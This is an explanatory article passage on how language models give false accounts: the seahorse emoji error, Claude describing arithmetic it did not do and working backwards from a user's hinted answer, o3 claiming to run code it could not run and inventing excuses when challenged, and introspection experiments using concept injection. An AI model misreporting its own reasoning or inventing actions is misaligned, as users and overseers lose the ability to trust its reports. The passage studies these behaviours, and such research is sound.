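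These explanations could be tested by asking about plausible animals that have no emoji and that hardly anyone misremembers as having one. The models should claim that these emoji exist too if they generalise from other sea animals, but should mostly answer correctly if they learned the error from people. Either explanation could account for the agreement between companies' models, as with the package names that several models invent.

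Vogel's results don't fit very well with Futurism's explanation of the behaviour, which is that chatbots are willing to bend the truth to satisfy users. The question allowed either answer and gave no sign of which one the user wanted. A long series of wrong emoji is also unlikely to satisfy a user.

### Whether current models still fail

At least one model still failed in late 2025. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, it went through dozens of emoji and at one point gave U+1F9AB, the code for the beaver emoji, as its final answer.

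There seem to be no published counts for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how many still make the error. A correct answer would also be harder to interpret now, because the web has many pages about the missing emoji, and a newer model may have been trained on them or may find them with a search. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI already had information about a blog post on the phenomenon when they gave their correct answers. A model could therefore answer correctly about seahorses and still respond as if any familiar animal has an emoji.

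That assumption is closer to what Suresh and colleagues were looking for in noise. Their experiments concern general expectations, such as CLIP's tendency to sort images into familiar categories, which aren't true or false by themselves. The belief that a seahorse emoji exists is specific and false. Researchers can check it against the official list of emoji, and one additional fact in the training data might correct it. If the models had only repeated a common human mistake, that correction would remove most of the problem, but if they had generalised from other animals, it would do little to change the underlying expectation.

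## Models' false accounts of their own reasoning and actions

Anyone can check a chatbot's claim about a seahorse emoji against the official list. Its claims about itself, such as how it solved a problem or whether it ran a program, are harder to check. Researchers can check these when they can trace the model's computation or control which tools it has.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the study that also traced Claude's "can't answer" features, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

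The attribution graph showed a different method, which uses two parallel paths, neither of which carries a 1. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The paths then combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Claude also uses the last-digit features outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, these features helped it predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced them with the features for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the features do what the graph suggests.

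Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain from explanations that people had written, but it had to work out how to add "in its head" without them. If so, Claude would probably have given the same explanation if it had added by some other method, so the explanation is little evidence of how it added.

### Working backwards from a hint

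Other false accounts depend more closely on what the model computed. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem in which it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. (For an angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.)

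In the graph, the 0.8 came from features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5. Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a step that would lead to it. Suppressing these features moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's steps consistently led to the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Claude always found 8, whatever the user suggested.

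Claude presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, so the working it showed was misleading. But the number still carried information about Claude's state, since it changed with the hint. The graph doesn't show why Claude used the hint, because attribution graphs don't trace what makes attention heads focus on one part of a prompt.

Without a hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one.

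### Actions that o3 did not take

Claude's use of a calculator was an invented action. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, 2025) reports many more by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Transluce, a research lab, tested o3 before its release and noticed that the model often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code.

To collect more cases, the researchers had another language model talk to o3 in ways that might draw out such claims. They then searched the transcripts with their own analysis tool, Docent. Because they were looking for this behaviour, the cases don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They found similar made-up claims in two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini.

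When users challenged o3's made-up claims, it often made up more to defend them. In one conversation, it gave a number it called a random prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. After the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error, then said the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. In another, it said it had run code outside ChatGPT on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and copied the numbers into its reply.

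Transluce proposed several causes. Some could affect any chatbot, such as ordinary hallucination and a tendency to agree with the user. Others apply mainly to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a task. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it has the tool when it doesn't. The system also discarded o3's hidden reasoning after each turn, so o3 could only guess when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer.

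Missing records can explain o3's later excuses better than its original claim, because its reasoning was still available when it made that claim. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to work through code that was too difficult for it, and report often finding intentional deception in its visible reasoning. If they are right, the model had the information it misreported, so these claims weren't confabulations. However, the cosine example shows that written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what a model computed.

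Later models give false accounts of their reasoning and actions less often, but they still do it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on typical ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8% for o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's games, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen secret numbers, then contradicted itself about them.

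### A word placed in the model's mouth

In these cases, researchers compared a model's account with what it had done. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed a model's activations and observed whether its account of itself changed too. Jack Lindsey, who also led the circuit study, tested nine Claude models and first published the work in October 2025.

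One experiment used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's reply for it. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct in the sense that they hadn't chosen the word.

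Lindsey then repeated the test after injecting the concept of bread into the model's activations. To find a direction for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_w$$

Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model processed the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. The text of the conversation stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently defended its reason. In another, it began to explain, acknowledged that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

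Over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey measured how often the model called the word accidental. Several controls support the conclusion that the injected concept caused the change:

- Injecting the matching word reduced these disavowals more than injecting an unrelated word, so disturbing the activations was not enough.
- Injecting the matching word after the prefilled reply had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the model's supposed choice.
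- Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had simply overwritten it.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, it peaked slightly over halfway through the layers.

A chatbot keeps only the text between turns, but its attention heads can read the activations at earlier positions, which the server stores or recomputes from that text. The model can therefore check whether a word fits what it had been about to predict. It can't recover a choice between equally likely words if it never wrote that choice down, as with the secret object in twenty questions.

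### A report can depend on a state and still be false

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would change if the state it describes changed. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier text. And the model must represent the fact about its state, such as having an unexpected thought about bread, rather than just have a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

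A report can be accurate or grounded without being both. For example, a model's correct statement that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded if the model says so only because it learned to in training.

| | The report depends on the state it describes | It probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| True | "I detect an injected thought about constellations", after that injection | "I am a transformer-based language model" |
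| False | "I meant to say bread", after an injection | "I carried the 1" |

Opus 4.1's claim about bread depends on its internal state, because changing only the activations changed the claim. The claim is still false, because Lindsey wrote the word. The model would arguably have been right to say that it had bread in mind, since the injection made the concept active before the word appeared. But it also claimed to have chosen the word and invented a reason for doing so, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this reason caused anything.

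The result also counts against the idea that models guess what a plausible speaker would say from the text alone, since that guess would have been the same with and without the injection. But the model could still be guessing, because the injection could have made the word seem to fit the conversation. If the model processes the sentence as if it had something to do with bread, it might well guess that a plausible speaker meant to say "bread". The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on internal information, but not that the model examines its own intentions.

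### Replacing the stored question

Injected vectors are artificial, so Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tried a similar test with activations from real prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 70B with eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the other named a particular topic, such as haggis.

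The chat model's topic was usually determined before it wrote the first word. In 50 answers to each open prompt at a temperature of 1, its topics varied much less than the base model's. Sampling therefore had little influence on the topic, and the model had something like a plan that a prefilled answer could contradict.

The researchers told the model to answer a prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. After the model had freely answered an open prompt, they replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from the haggis prompt. In all eight pairs, doing this at some point made the model wrongly report a prefill.

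They also tried the reverse, prefilling an answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is". The model detected the prefill, but no longer did so when they replaced the stored activations with those from the haggis prompt. Across the five topics they tested this way, the probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. It fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the others.

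The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored information only when it has to give a verdict. But the stored activations represent the user's question as well as any plan for answering it, so the changed verdict may only reflect the mismatch between an answer about pizza and a question about haggis. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on internal activations, but not whether it depends on a stored intention or on the stored question.

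### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey's best-known test was to tell the model that half of the trials would involve an injected "thought", then ask whether it noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before naming the concept, so it couldn't detect the injection by reading its own answer.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Success or detection rate |
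|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | About 20% |
| Same, but the model may discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% of 50 trials |
| Random vector injected at a greater strength | 9% of 100 trials |
| Concept injected, but the prompt asks only whether anything is unusual | 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness |
| Nothing injected | 0% of 100 trials |

The second row shows a test of whether an injected concept makes the model claim a detection just so that it can talk about the concept. The rate hardly changed when the model had another way to talk about it. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking 20 kinds of question whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The model didn't say yes more often, so the injections don't seem to cause a general bias towards agreement.

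Even in the best setting, Opus 4.1 failed about four times out of five. It often denied noticing anything, sometimes in words that revealed the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could take over the response completely, as when an injection of "vegetables" led the model to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

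Models did better on a separate test, in which Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models did well above chance at getting both right. But removing the instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models much worse, so this ability also depends heavily on the prompt.

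### When models guess "apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When nothing was injected, Qwen reported no thought in any of 30 trials, and Llama reported none in 50. Qwen detected the injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

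"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's, and was the most common wrong guess for both. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, with no clear connection to the injected concepts. They therefore mainly reflected each model's default output, and were neither random nor readings of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald couldn't fully explain the preference for "apple".

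Their other results also suggest that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are separate processes. Qwen gave wrong guesses after about 12 words on average, while correct ones took up to about 43, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the detection rate barely changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Many correct answers may therefore occur because the injection pushes the model to talk about the concept, which it then names as the thought without having identified it first.

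Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, injections made Qwen say yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this didn't happen. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections more often than this, so a tendency to say yes can explain only part of the result.

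### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. Its claims revealed nothing about its activations, and it was apparently just continuing the conversation plausibly. The chat model detected some of the injections and made no false claims in the standard test.

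To find out which part of post-training made the difference, the researchers tested an OLMo model at several stages. The ability appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, but not after training on example answers. Repeating the preference training with the preferences shuffled removed nearly all of the benefit, so the model needed the contrast between better and worse answers.

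The researchers found "gate" features in Gemma that make the model answer no by default. Injected concepts activate various features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates, much as a familiar name suppresses Claude's "can't answer" features. The denial is therefore partly a learned habit. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusals, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while its false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%.

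A model can therefore falsely say that it notices nothing when its activations contain signs of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found such signs in trials where Qwen and Llama denied detecting anything. At middle layers, the logit lens often showed "yes" as 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

The setting also affects the chat model's claims. Gemma made no false claims when the researchers reversed or removed the user and assistant roles, although it detected fewer injections. It did make false claims when the test was written as a story about an AI or a dialogue between a researcher and an AI. The "plausible speaker" explanation therefore fits base models and fictional settings well, but not the chat model's ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one in an ordinary conversation.

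### Whether detection is introspection

Even a reliable detector might respond only to something unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials that changed the prompt without directly altering the model's activations. In these trials, the user told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

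When the only choices were an injected thought or no interference, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called the altered prompts injections. Neither option described what had happened, so this alone isn't a serious error. But the models also failed when the researchers added the correct option, manipulation through the text. Llama did little better than chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no interference. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so the models could have identified it by reading.

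Singh and colleagues conclude that the detections may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better. They also point out that high accuracy wouldn't be enough to show introspection. A simple program could report that a model's activations had been altered whenever their size passed some threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but few people would call this introspection.

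Some apparent self-knowledge doesn't require access to the model's internal state. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels about as well from the input words alone. In one case, the labels described whether Gemma 3 27B favoured a fact it had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma predicted its own labels with 42% to 48% accuracy, depending on the label, while a classifier that saw only the names involved reached 48% to 57%.

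Training can make models better at reporting injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to report brief injections and correctly named "volcano", a concept it hadn't seen in training. But the training may have added a detector for this one task, in which case the model could still give a false account of its other reasoning, such as how it adds 36 and 59.
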